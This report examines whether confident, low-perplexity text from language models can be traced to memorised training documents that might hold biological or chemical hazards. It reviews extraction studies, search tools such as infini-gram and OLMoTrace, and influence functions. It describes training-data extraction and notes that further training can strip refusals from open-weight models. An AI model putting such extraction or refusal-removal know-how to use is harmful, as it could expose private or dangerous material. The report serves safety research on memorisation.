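# Low-perplexity text from language models and the exposure of biological and chemical hazards in training data

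## How confident text might reveal dangerous training documents

A large language model continues a given text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. In some stretches of output, the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation at every step. Researchers call this low-perplexity text, and a common suspicion is that the model is copying it from a document in its training data. If so, such stretches might lead an investigator back to the original documents, a few of which might describe biological or chemical weapons.

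### Token probabilities and perplexity

A model reads and writes tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in Pythia, a family of open research models) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, give the standard formula:

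probability of a token = exp(z/T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary)

The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token gets a probability of 73% at T = 1, 81% at T = 0.7 and 98% at T = 0.25. The model is the same in all three cases, so a threshold for "confident" text means little without a stated temperature.

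The perplexity of a single token is the inverse of its probability. For a passage of n tokens it is the geometric average of those inverses:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model might continue the prompt "She spread her toast with" with "orange marmalade" and a full stop, giving "orange" a probability of 0.2, "marmalade" 0.7 and the full stop 0.9. The product of these probabilities is 0.126, and its inverse is about 7.9. The perplexity is the cube root of that inverse, about 2, which is the same average uncertainty as a coin toss. If the model continues "Twinkle, twinkle, little" with "star", a comma and "how", at probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the perplexity is 1.03, close to the value of 1 that would mean certainty.

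A span of text can have a low average perplexity even if the model gave one of its tokens a low probability. Wuhrmann and colleagues therefore require every token in a low-perplexity span to have a probability of at least 0.9, which is a token perplexity of at most 1.11. Every token in the nursery rhyme meets this condition, but only the full stop does in the marmalade sentence. Confidence here means only that the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens, so a confident model can still be wrong.

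### Training text, memorisation and open weights

The model learns these probabilities from its corpus, which is all the text developers train it on. These corpora are too large for anyone to read. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that the corpus of Apertus, a Swiss model with public training data, contains 15.2 trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from general web crawls. Most developers disclose only broad information about their corpora.

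Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, but it also leaves some particular passages stored in the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters hold that text in some form. Extraction happens when someone prompts for memorised text and it appears in the output. A model can hold a passage that no known prompt extracts. Reproduction is the neutral term for training text appearing in an output, whether deliberately or not.

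Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that models trained on data containing duplicates generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data, and that models seldom memorise rare passages. Larger models memorise more, and do so earlier in training.

Much of the biology and chemistry in a training corpus is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate science but could also help someone cause harm. An account of how a disease spreads helps people plan vaccination campaigns, but it could in principle help an attacker. Developers test models for such knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, uses 1,273 questions on biological systems, pathogens and biotechnology. Hazardous text is a much narrower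 category, limited to text that would materially help someone make or use a weapon.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that serves a model from its own computers can check each answer before a user sees it, but the user of an open-weight model controls the whole system. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point out that further training can also remove learned refusals. They conclude that the only reliable protection is to analyse and curate the training data. This is a strong conclusion, and it assumes that dangerous text in the corpus would come out again in a usable form. That assumption has several parts.

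### Four claims in the chain

The worry about confident text joins four claims, each of which can fail while the others hold:

1. The model's confidence marks copying from a training document.
2. The document is hazardous.
3. The output reproduces enough of the document, and reproduces it correctly.
4. The reader gains something that they could not easily get elsewhere.

Copying has the most research behind it. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), an earlier survey, describes the method that established the link between low perplexity and memorisation, in which researchers generate many samples, keep the most probable ones, and find memorised text among them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) confirmed that low-perplexity sequences are far more likely to be memorised than high-perplexity ones. But text can also be predictable without being copied. For example, a reader can continue "41,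 42, 43" with 44 without having seen that list before.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, with Wikipedia text and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It succeeded about 24% as often on passages outside its training data as on passages in it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying at that length was due to the text being predictable. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a cruder form of this problem when they ranked a DNA model's outputs by perplexity and the lowest values went mostly to repetitive sequences.

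*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* found that perplexity predicts memorisation well for rare text but poorly for text with many duplicates in the corpus. Specialised documents on weapons are probably rare, so perplexity would work best as a signal for them. But the survey evidence about repetition suggests that models memorise rare text the least, which would leave less of this material to find.

Technical vocabulary in a source document does not establish that the document is hazardous. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched a large part of the Apertus corpus for 17 chemical terms with some connection to weapons and found about 2.96 million English documents containing at least one. The highest counts were for compounds familiar to the general public, and most documents that mention them do so for reasons unrelated to weapons. A few rarer terms have a much clearer connection to weapons, and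 these appeared in substantial numbers outside English, which is a good reason to check more than one language. But a document can name a substance without explaining how to make it, and the number of such documents in a corpus is not evidence of what a model will output.

How much text must be extracted depends on what one wants to prove. Cooper gives the usual minimum for a claim of extraction as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches are too often coincidence. A passage of that length can be enough to show that a model memorised a page, but it is seldom enough to follow a procedure. Models can produce much longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, and Cooper describes the near-verbatim extraction of an entire *Harry Potter* novel from the open-weight Llama 3.1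 70B. However, famous novels tend to be repeated in a web corpus, which makes them easier to extract than hazardous documents, which lack that repetition.

It is harder to establish that a copied passage is correct than that it is long. A bread recipe with 50 grams of salt instead of the original 5 would still count as a near-perfect copy, but the loaf would be inedible, whereas a wrong word in a novel hardly matters. Copied text can also come from more than one source. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found answers in which nearly all the text existed somewhere online, often as snippets that the model had combined from several sources. Every fragment of such an answer can be copied faithfully, yet together they can form a procedure that nobody ever wrote or tried.

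The claim about what the reader gains needs a point of comparison, and the conclusion depends largely on which one is chosen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial relative to open-weight models that people can already download. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also compares its model with others of similar ability, reporting a score of 78.1% on the biology questions, against 83.2% to 86.4% for three competitors. These comparisons help assess whether one more release makes things worse, but they do not show how much any of the models adds to what people can find with a library and a search engine. The capability of models in general could rise gradually even if each new model's contribution looked immaterial compared with the last.

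The stronger the evidence that a model copied a passage word for word from a public web page, the more likely it is that the reader could have found the page without the model, and so gained little from the model's output. There are exceptions, since a page can disappear after a crawler has copied it or be in a language the reader does not know, but somebody has to show that one of them applies.

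A break in the chain also doesn't prove a model safe, because the chain tests only one way of finding hazards. A confident passage that matches no document can't be traced to a source this way, but it might still be dangerous, since a model can assemble harmful advice from harmless pieces or restate a source in new words.

### Where the question comes from

The methods grew out of concerns about privacy and copyright. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues trace them to experiments in 2021, in which researchers recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it with partial strings. The survey stresses the risks of leaked personal information and copyright violations. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built to study memorisation, also covers privacy and copyright. Its designers inserted passages into the training data to imitate those risks and test-set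 contamination.

Wuhrmann and colleagues applied these tools to technical subjects. They tested the hypothesis that long low-perplexity sequences are either degenerate text, such as endless loops, or verbatim copies. To do this, they traced confident passages from Pythia to its training corpus, using prompts from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They chose these fields because they have distinctive terminology and the researchers had enough experience in them to check the output. Fewer than half of the short pieces they searched for had an exact match in the corpus.

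Two of those four subjects sound close to biological and chemical hazards, which may be why the study raises the question of whether confident text could reveal dangerous training documents. But the study did not test hazardous text, and its method does not sort passages by danger. Its ethics statement is about personal data and copyrighted material.

A partial search of preprints found no later study that selects confident passages and checks them for biological or chemical hazards. *TRACEALIGN* (Das, Jain and Chadha, 2025) comes closest. It matches unsafe answers to unsafe training text, but it does not select by confidence, and none of its five subject areas is biological or chemical weapons. The Apertus search, which was partly the work of the same researchers as the Pythia study, does concern chemical weapons, but it covered only the corpus. Evidence for all the steps from a confident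 passage to a usable hazard has to come from separate lines of work designed for other purposes.

### The accidental reader and the deliberate misuser

Such text might reach an accidental reader, an ordinary user who asks for an essay or an explanation and unknowingly gets part of someone else's document. It might also reach a misuser, who wants dangerous material and will work to get it.

Accidental exposure matters a great deal for privacy and copyright. A private telephone number, for example, has leaked once it appears on the screen, whatever the reader intends. Harm from biological or chemical weapons requires someone who intends to cause it and is able to, so a student who stumbles on a fragment of a hazardous paper is usually no danger to anyone. Several of the best measurements capture how often models reproduce training data by accident, which is therefore a weaker guide to biological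 and chemical risk than to the risks researchers designed those measurements to study.

Aerni and colleagues studied how much chat models copy from training data when users aren't trying to extract it. They gave models from 2024 everyday writing tasks and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text, which stood in for the undisclosed training data. On average, up to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, but only about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, which is relevant here because technical instructions are closer to an encyclopedia article than to a short story.

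Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compare the two situations using three models whose entire training corpora they could search. They distinguish propensity, which is how much a model reproduces when nobody is trying to make it, from the capability that a deliberate attempt reveals. The longest match between a model's output and the corpus averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompts were ordinary sentences, and 25 to 32 when they were the first 50 tokens of training documents. With no prompt, or with one common word, the models reproduced about as much as they did from the training-document openings, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and corpus, though most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates. An empty prompt doesn't represent how an accidental reader or a misuser would use a model, so a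 headline figure from that setting could mislead in a discussion of either.

Even the deliberate test only partly matches a misuser's situation. It uses the opening of a document to recover the rest, and a person who has the opening may well have the whole document. A misuser without the document has to ask in other ways and then judge whether the answer is right, possibly without the training to do so. However, they can try many times, and if the model is open-weight, no company monitors the attempts. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only other sources, reflect this person's situation better than any count of matching tokens.

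## Finding confident passages and tracing them to their sources

Tracing a confident passage requires the model's probabilities, a rule for selecting passages and a searchable copy of the training corpus. Wuhrmann and colleagues combined these in a small study presented at a student research workshop in July 2025. Other groups have built more powerful search tools, some of which find any part of an answer that also occurs in the corpus, regardless of the model's confidence.

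### From prompt to window

Wuhrmann and colleagues used the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on The Pile, a public collection of text that comes to about 300 billion tokens. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The researchers took 40 Wikipedia articles on each of their four topics and cut a random quotation of 20 to 40 tokens from each article. The articles came from the copy of Wikipedia in The Pile, so they were part of Pythia's training data.
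2. Pythia continued each quotation five times, which gave 200 continuations per topic and 800 in all.
3. The researchers marked every token that passed the 0.9 threshold, which they write as a base-2 logarithm of the perplexity of at most 0.152.
4. They kept every unbroken run of six or more marked tokens and cut it into overlapping windows of six tokens, moving along one token at a time.
5. They searched The Pile for each window and counted the exact matches.

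The temperature was 0.7. At each step, the software kept only the 20 most probable tokens, then cut that list to the top tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.9 reaches that total alone. If the software applies the temperature before this cut, as it usually does, only one token remains at each step of a confident span, so sampling adds randomness only to the surrounding text.

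The spans averaged 12 to 14 tokens, depending on the topic, but their lengths varied widely. A span of n tokens contains n − 5 six-token windows, so a span of nine tokens contains four. Suppose the model confidently writes "put the kettle on and wait for it to", with one token per word, and the corpus contains "put the kettle on and wait" but not the rest. One window matches and three don't. The study's match rates are for windows rather than spans, so a long span counts for much more than a short one. Neighbouring windows also share five of their six tokens, so several thousand windows provide much less independent evidence than several thousand separate passages would.

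Wuhrmann and colleagues chose a length of six tokens to avoid random matches, but that may be too short. Barmina and colleagues looked up sentences that did not occur in full in their training corpora and still found matching pieces averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens. Their corpora and tokens differ from those of the Pythia study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a six-token match is weak evidence of copying.

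The researchers also measured each window's perplexity without the text before it, which they call standalone perplexity. A phrase can be nearly certain in context but surprising by itself, for example when the model repeats an odd phrase from the prompt. Standalone perplexity was not the reliable sign of nonsense they had hoped for, because some coherent windows had high values and endless loops often had low ones.

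### Matches by topic

Of the 4,701 windows, 1,909 (41%) had at least one exact match in The Pile. The table gives Wuhrmann and colleagues' results by topic, and each percentage is a share of the windows in that row.

| Topic | Windows | Any match | No match | 1–4 matches | 5–49 matches | 50 or more | Repeats the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% | 7.9% |
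| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 32% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% | 15% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% | 59% | | | | 21% |

The researchers write in their introduction that 30% to 60% of the confident spans had no match, but their results range from 33% to 75%. The counts support the 75% figure, since 776 of the 1,040 nuclear physics windows had no match. The range from the results is therefore the better one to quote.

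The researchers sorted the windows into four groups by number of matches. They call windows with no match "synthetic coherence", those with one to four "memorization", those with five to 49 "segmental replication", and the rest "frequently encountered text". They acknowledge that the cut-offs of 5 and 50 are arbitrary and that the boundaries between groups are not sharp. A count of matches is also not enough to justify the names. For example, they classify "alcohol, sugar, water, and" as "memorization", though the phrase contains no specialised knowledge.

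Windows with 1 to 49 matches are useful for tracing because a person could read all the matching documents. About 20% of windows fall in this range. Drugs have by far the highest match rate, which the researchers attribute to long, repetitive drug names and the large amount of biomedical literature in The Pile. But drug windows are slightly less likely than those in any other topic to be traceable to a particular source, because half of them have 50 or more matches and only about 17% have 1 to 49.

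In one of the traceable cases, Pythia generated an explanation of message authentication codes, short pieces of data that let a recipient check who sent a message. A phrase it generated with high confidence, about a secret known only to the sender, matched a single document in The Pile, which was software documentation from GitHub. The phrase did not mention authentication codes, but the document was about them. As in this case, tracing should lead from a fragment to a document on the same subject, which an investigator can then read. The researchers present the case as an example and don't estimate how often a match leads to a relevant document.

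The last column of the table shows a problem with the prompts, which came from The Pile. When Pythia repeats part of its prompt, the repeated text is likely to match The Pile even if the model has memorised nothing. In genetics, 386 windows repeated the prompt and 481 had a match. The researchers describe the repeats as a portion of the matched windows. If that is right, about four-fifths of the genetics matches could be the model copying text from its prompt. The researchers kept these windows in their counts and acknowledge that the choice of prompts inflates some of the counts. Prompts written specially for the test would largely avoid the problem.

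### How temperature changes the threshold

The pipeline uses probabilities computed after temperature scaling, so its threshold is much easier to pass at a low temperature than at a high one.

With only two candidate tokens, the effect is easy to calculate. If the model's raw probability for a token (its probability at T = 1) is p, the odds in its favour are p ÷ (1 − p). Dividing the scores by T raises these odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the token passes if

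p ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 9^T

At T = 0.7, the raw odds must be at least 4.66, a raw probability of about 0.82. At T = 0.2, they must be at least 1.55, a raw probability of about 0.61.

Suppose the model, continuing "She spread her toast with", gives "butter" a raw probability of 0.65 and "jam" 0.35. The probability of "butter" becomes 0.71 at T = 0.7, well short of the threshold, but 0.96 at T = 0.2, which passes. The raw probability needed to pass is even lower when several tokens share the remainder. At T = 0.2, a token with a raw probability of 0.48 passes against two rivals with 0.26 each, although the raw probability that one of the rivals comes next is 0.52.

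Wuhrmann and colleagues repeated their genetics test at six temperatures. The table shows their counts next to the raw probability a token needs in the two-candidate case.

| Temperature | Raw probability needed | Genetics windows | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 1,337 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 1,913 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3,297 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 4,523 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 6,127 | 31% |
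| 0.2 | 0.61 | 8,787 | 33% |

The number of windows rises more than sixfold from the highest temperature to the lowest, although the model and what it has memorised stay the same. Part of the rise must occur because windows qualify as confident more easily at low temperatures. Another part comes from changes in the text. The researchers saw more loops and repetition at low temperatures, and a long loop produces many confident windows. The published counts do not separate these two effects, but an experimenter could do so by generating text at any temperature and scoring it with the raw probabilities. This would also make results from different studies comparable.

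The share of windows with a match stays between 31% and 36%. Model size has a similar effect on the counts. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, produced 8,528 genetics windows at the standard temperature, of which 34% had a match. A large number of confident windows could therefore result from a low temperature or a weak model, so the count alone does not measure how much training text a model reproduces.

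### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

Wuhrmann and colleagues searched The Pile for 4,701 windows using the search engine described in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). Reading the whole corpus once for each window would be far too slow, so the engine uses a suffix array, which works like an alphabetical index to every position in the corpus.

A suffix is all the text from one position to the end. Take a corpus of seven words: "rain on hills and rain on roofs". It has seven suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

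| Place in the list | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and rain on roofs |
| 2 | 3 | hills and rain on roofs |
| 3 | 2 | on hills and rain on roofs |
| 4 | 6 | on roofs |
| 5 | 1 | rain on hills and rain on roofs |
| 6 | 5 | rain on roofs |
| 7 | 7 | roofs |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 3, 2, 6, 1, 5, 7. The computer stores only these numbers and one copy of the text, since it can look up any suffix from its starting position.

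In the sorted list, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find "rain on", the program looks at the middle entry, "on roofs". "Rain" comes later in the alphabet, so the program can ignore the first half of the list. It keeps halving what remains until it reaches the fifth and sixth entries, which give the phrase's positions in the text, 1 and 5. The number of entries in this block is the number of matches. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings, and doubling the size of the corpus adds one more.

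Infini-gram does the same with the numbers that stand for tokens. It uses two bytes for each token and five for its position, or seven bytes per token. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes, and one large computer built it in about two days. The index stays on disk, and counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A simple table of counts for every five-token phrase in the same corpus would take up 28 terabytes and could not be used for a six-token window.

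Exact search misses a match if even one comma differs. The Pythia study could also miss matches because Pythia and the infini-gram index used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a window ends with the token "marm", the first part of "marmalade", but the index has stored the word as "mar" and "malade", the search can fail even though the text is in the corpus. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend building the index with the model's own tokenizer. They do not say how many matches they missed because of the mismatch, so some of the windows without a match may in fact have one.

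### Starting from the match

Another approach is to search the training data for any part of an answer, regardless of the model's confidence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It shows users which parts of an answer occur word for word in that data.

OLMoTrace begins by finding the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. With the sorted list, it needs only one lookup per token, rather than trying longer and longer phrases until one fails, and it can run all the lookups at the same time. Suppose an answer contains "rain on rivers" and the corpus is the seven-word example above. The phrase isn't in the list, but alphabetically it belongs between "rain on hills and rain on roofs" and "rain on roofs". In a sorted list, no entry shares a longer beginning with a phrase than its closest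 neighbours do. Both neighbours here begin with "rain on", so the longest match is two words. OLMoTrace doesn't let a match run past the end of a sentence, and it removes any match that lies inside a longer one.

Many of the remaining matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. If each word of "at the end of the" makes up one in a hundred words of the corpus, the product is 1 in 10 billion. If each word of "marzipan hedgehog competition" makes up one in a million, the product is 1 in a billion billion, so this phrase ranks as much rarer despite being shorter. Length also matters, because each additional word lowers the product. The number of matches kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which comes to 23 matches for an answer of average length.

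The system then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, searching 4.6 trillion tokens took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. An OpenAI model rated the top document as relevant 63% of the time. When Liu and colleagues ranked matches by length alone, the documents were less relevant.

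Because OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's probabilities, it can find a copied passage even if the model gave one of its words a low probability. The Pythia pipeline would break up or miss such a passage. But OLMoTrace ranks text with rare words higher, which could be a drawback in a search for dangerous instructions. "Stir it well and leave it overnight" may be an essential step in a recipe, but it would rank far below an unusual surname.

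Barmina and colleagues wrote an open version called SimpleTrace, which handles large batches of answers, because they found that the published OLMoTrace code did not include the tracing program itself. They needed it for their experiments on how often models reproduce training text without being pushed to. The main steps are the same, but there are three changes that matter for evidence:

- A match can continue past the end of a sentence, so that SimpleTrace doesn't split up lists and computer code. It must be at least four tokens long.
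- SimpleTrace merges two overlapping matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. A corpus might contain "boil the eggs for six minutes" and "six minutes from the station", but not the two joined together. OLMoTrace would merge them and highlight a passage that nobody wrote.
- SimpleTrace also looks up the whole answer, to detect complete copies.

The researchers tested SimpleTrace with 360 queries made from real training documents. It found the exact text every time and returned the original document for 357 of them. The other three texts each occurred in more than ten documents, and SimpleTrace returned ten that did not include the original. It was also about 19 times as fast as their reconstruction of OLMoTrace on the largest corpus. However, SimpleTrace needs a large index. For the training data of OLMo 3, about 6 trillion tokens, the index takes up 52 terabytes and took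 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build.

### Searching for near-copies

A model can change a word or two of a source and still reproduce its important content. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that can find such near-copies. It represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that similar words have similar vectors, and accepts replaced, added or missing words as long as the whole phrase stays similar enough to the one searched for.

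The search is difficult because a phrase can have so many variations. If each word in a ten-word phrase had five acceptable alternatives, there would be nearly 10 million phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrase up one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus. For "strong black coffee", it might start with "strong", "powerful" and "sturdy", extend each with words similar to "black", and drop "sturdy dark" if the corpus doesn't contain it. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, about twice the size of infini-gram's index for the same text.

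Yoneda and colleagues tested soft search by looking for exam questions that had leaked into training data. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of them by hand. Of those 29, 18 had slightly different wording and 11 were the same question with different numbers. The gain over exact search was modest, at least for this kind of text.

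The cases with different numbers are especially relevant to instructions. Soft search could trace a bread recipe to its source even if the model had changed 5 grams of salt to 50. But it would report the two recipes as similar, so someone would still have to compare the quantities. Soft search also compares single words, so it doesn't recognise that "U.S." and "United States" mean the same thing, and it is likely to miss a full paraphrase.

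A search for copied computer code must also allow for renamed variables, because a model often copies a program's structure but changes the names. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) first use vectors representing whole pieces of code to select 100 candidates from the corpus, then rank these by how many short character sequences they share with the model's output. This kind of two-stage search might also suit technical instructions, since it doesn't depend on one unbroken match. But Gurioli and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't establish that the model memorised the matching text.

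### Asking which documents caused the output

None of these searches shows that a document influenced the answer. A page may contain the same sentence as the answer but have had no noticeable effect, because the model learned the sentence from a hundred other pages. Another page may have taught the model something important that the model now expresses in different words.

The direct test would be to remove a document from the corpus, train the model again and see whether the output changes. Doing this for each of billions of documents is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the model's parameters would shift if one training document counted slightly less, and how this shift would change the probability of the output. In its usual form, the estimate is

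influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on that text. H is a matrix that describes how the effect of changing one parameter depends on the others. It has one row and one column for each parameter in the model, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates point to the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a given fact, such as the capital of a country. For facts that only the model with the sentences had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. Among the ten top-ranked sentences, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact. With a model trained on Wikipedia, one of the methods mostly returned sentences that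 mentioned only one half, such as the city without the country. Results were much better for some grammatical patterns, reaching 86%.

These models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the OLMo 3 corpus, yet the experiments took 1,730 hours on graphics processors, compared with about 120 for the whole Pythia study. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the generated text instead. They adjust the model slightly to make that text more or less likely, then measure which training documents it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but their method also requires running the model on the training documents.

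Even with a good estimate of influence, a developer may not know what to delete. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss an experiment in which other researchers removed the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic language. Toxicity fell by no more than 10%. For dangerous instructions, it would be sensible to find candidate documents with a text search that takes little compute, and save causal methods for the few cases in which the cause matters.

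### Access to the corpus and the index

Outsiders can't trace confident passages to their sources if the training corpus is secret. Wuhrmann and colleagues note that their method needs an index of the training data, which is not available for state-of-the-art models. Barmina and colleagues had to rule out most open-weight models because their developers publish the parameters but not the complete data. Outsiders can still record these models' probabilities and collect confident passages. With a commercial model that only its owner can run, even the probabilities may be unavailable.

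A copy of the public web can substitute for the training data, as in the work of Aerni and colleagues. A match shows that the text exists online, which makes it likely that the model saw it in training but doesn't prove it. A missing match is only weak evidence that the model didn't see the text, because the source could be a licensed book, a private dataset or a page that has since disappeared. A general copy of the web might also lack specialised technical documents.

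Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider can search the full training data. A company could therefore let outside examiners submit passages for tracing without handing over the corpus. The examiners would have to trust or verify that the index was complete.

The index also creates a risk. An infini-gram index contains the whole text of the corpus as tokens, so anyone who copies the index has copied the documents. A search page reveals less, but OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens around each match and up to 500 on request, so a harmless fragment can lead a reader to the rest of a document. Liu and colleagues warn that their system could make problematic training text easier to find. Barmina and colleagues consider the risk of misuse acceptable, partly because tracing requires full access to the corpus. That argument is reasonable for someone who already has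 the data, but it doesn't hold for a public search page, which visitors can use without access to the corpus.

An index of only hazardous documents would be much more dangerous than an index of everything, because whoever builds it has already found those documents, judged them and put them in one place. In a general corpus, the few hazardous documents are hard to find among billions of others. Matlin and colleagues raise a related concern that maps linking a model's abilities to the data behind them could help someone concentrate harmful skills in a new model.

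The holder of such an index would need to keep it on closed machines, limit and record searches, and return a count or a yes-or-no answer instead of the text. Even a yes-or-no answer could show that experts considered a certain wording dangerous enough to include. Wuhrmann and colleagues could publish their matching phrases and describe the source documents because the material was harmless. A study of hazardous text would have to leave most of that out, which would make it harder for other researchers to check.

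## What a confident passage shows about copying

If low perplexity is a sign of copying, an investigator who finds a confident window should have a good chance of finding the document it came from. The predictive value of confident windows is the share that lead to a source. Wuhrmann and colleagues published enough data to estimate this share for Pythia, but not enough to show that confident windows lead to a source more often than other windows do.

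### How often a confident window leads to a source

Multiplying the number of windows in each topic by the percentages in each match group gives these counts:

| Topic | Windows | 1–4 matches | 5–49 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 11% = 147 | 13% = 174 |
| Drugs | 988 | 7.5% = 74 | 9.3% = 92 |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 7.7% = 103 | 11% = 147 |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 8.1% = 84 | 9.3% = 97 |
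| All | 4,701 | 408 | 510 |

About 9% of the confident windows (408 ÷ 4,701) had 1 to 4 matches, and about 20% (918 ÷ 4,701) had 1 to 49, which gives a list of documents short enough to read.

Even these figures are probably too high, because they include the windows that repeated the prompt. If all of those windows matched, excluding them would reduce the overall match rate from 41% to about 25%.

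### The missing comparison

Wuhrmann and colleagues report no match rate for the ordinary, less confident windows in the same texts, so their results cannot show that confidence raises the chance of a match. Similarly, if 41% of people who carry umbrellas own a cat, we can't tell whether the two are related without knowing what share of people without umbrellas own one.

An earlier study, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, gives a rough idea of the ordinary rate. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed The Pile with Pythia's tokenizer and looked up everything that Pythia models wrote, regardless of confidence. The Pile contained 7% of the ten-token sequences that the largest model wrote with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and 29% at a temperature of 0.5.

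Any ten-token match contains six-token matches, so the rate for six-token windows must be at least about as high. At the same temperature of 0.5, only 33% of the confident genetics windows matched. Ordinary text may therefore match The Pile at least as often as confident text does. The comparison is rough, because Merrill and colleagues used a larger model, gave it no prompt and let it write about anything, including software licences. But it is a good reason not to treat a 41% match rate as evidence of a special link between confidence and copying.

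Sampling settings also affect the length of matches. Merrill and colleagues measured the longest match ending at each token. The average was 6.2 tokens with plain sampling, 11.3 when the software kept only the 20 most probable tokens, and 15.0 when it kept only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.85. The pipeline for confident windows used both restrictions and a reduced temperature, which probably increased matching throughout its output. The average was 4.7 tokens for text that people wrote after The Pile was complete, so even new human writing often comes close to a six-token match.

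A control experiment would need no new technology:

1. Write new prompts that do not occur in the corpus, generate text from them, and record the model's raw probabilities.
2. Cut all the output into six-token windows and sort them into bands by their least probable token.
3. Set aside windows that repeat the prompt or earlier output.
4. Search for the rest in an index built with the model's own tokenizer, counting rare and common matches separately.
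5. Compare the bands within each topic, treating all the text from one prompt as a single cluster, since overlapping windows are not independent.

If 20% of confident windows and 5% of the least confident ones had between one and 49 matches, a confident window would be four times as likely to have a traceable source. If the rate were 20% in both bands, choosing confident windows would work no better than choosing windows at random.

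The experiment would probably find some effect. Merrill and colleagues show that Pythia models predict the ends of training sequences better when those sequences appear more often in the corpus. But this mainly suggests that confident windows will have many matches, which doesn't much help someone looking for a rare document.

### Confident text that the model did not copy

A false alarm is a confident passage that the model produced without drawing on any particular training document. The simplest cause is text already in the prompt. In one of Wuhrmann and colleagues' examples, Pythia was given two sentences about cryptographic standards and repeated them several times with small changes. Each repetition gives the model another copy to continue from, so it can assign the next word a probability close to 1 without having memorised anything.

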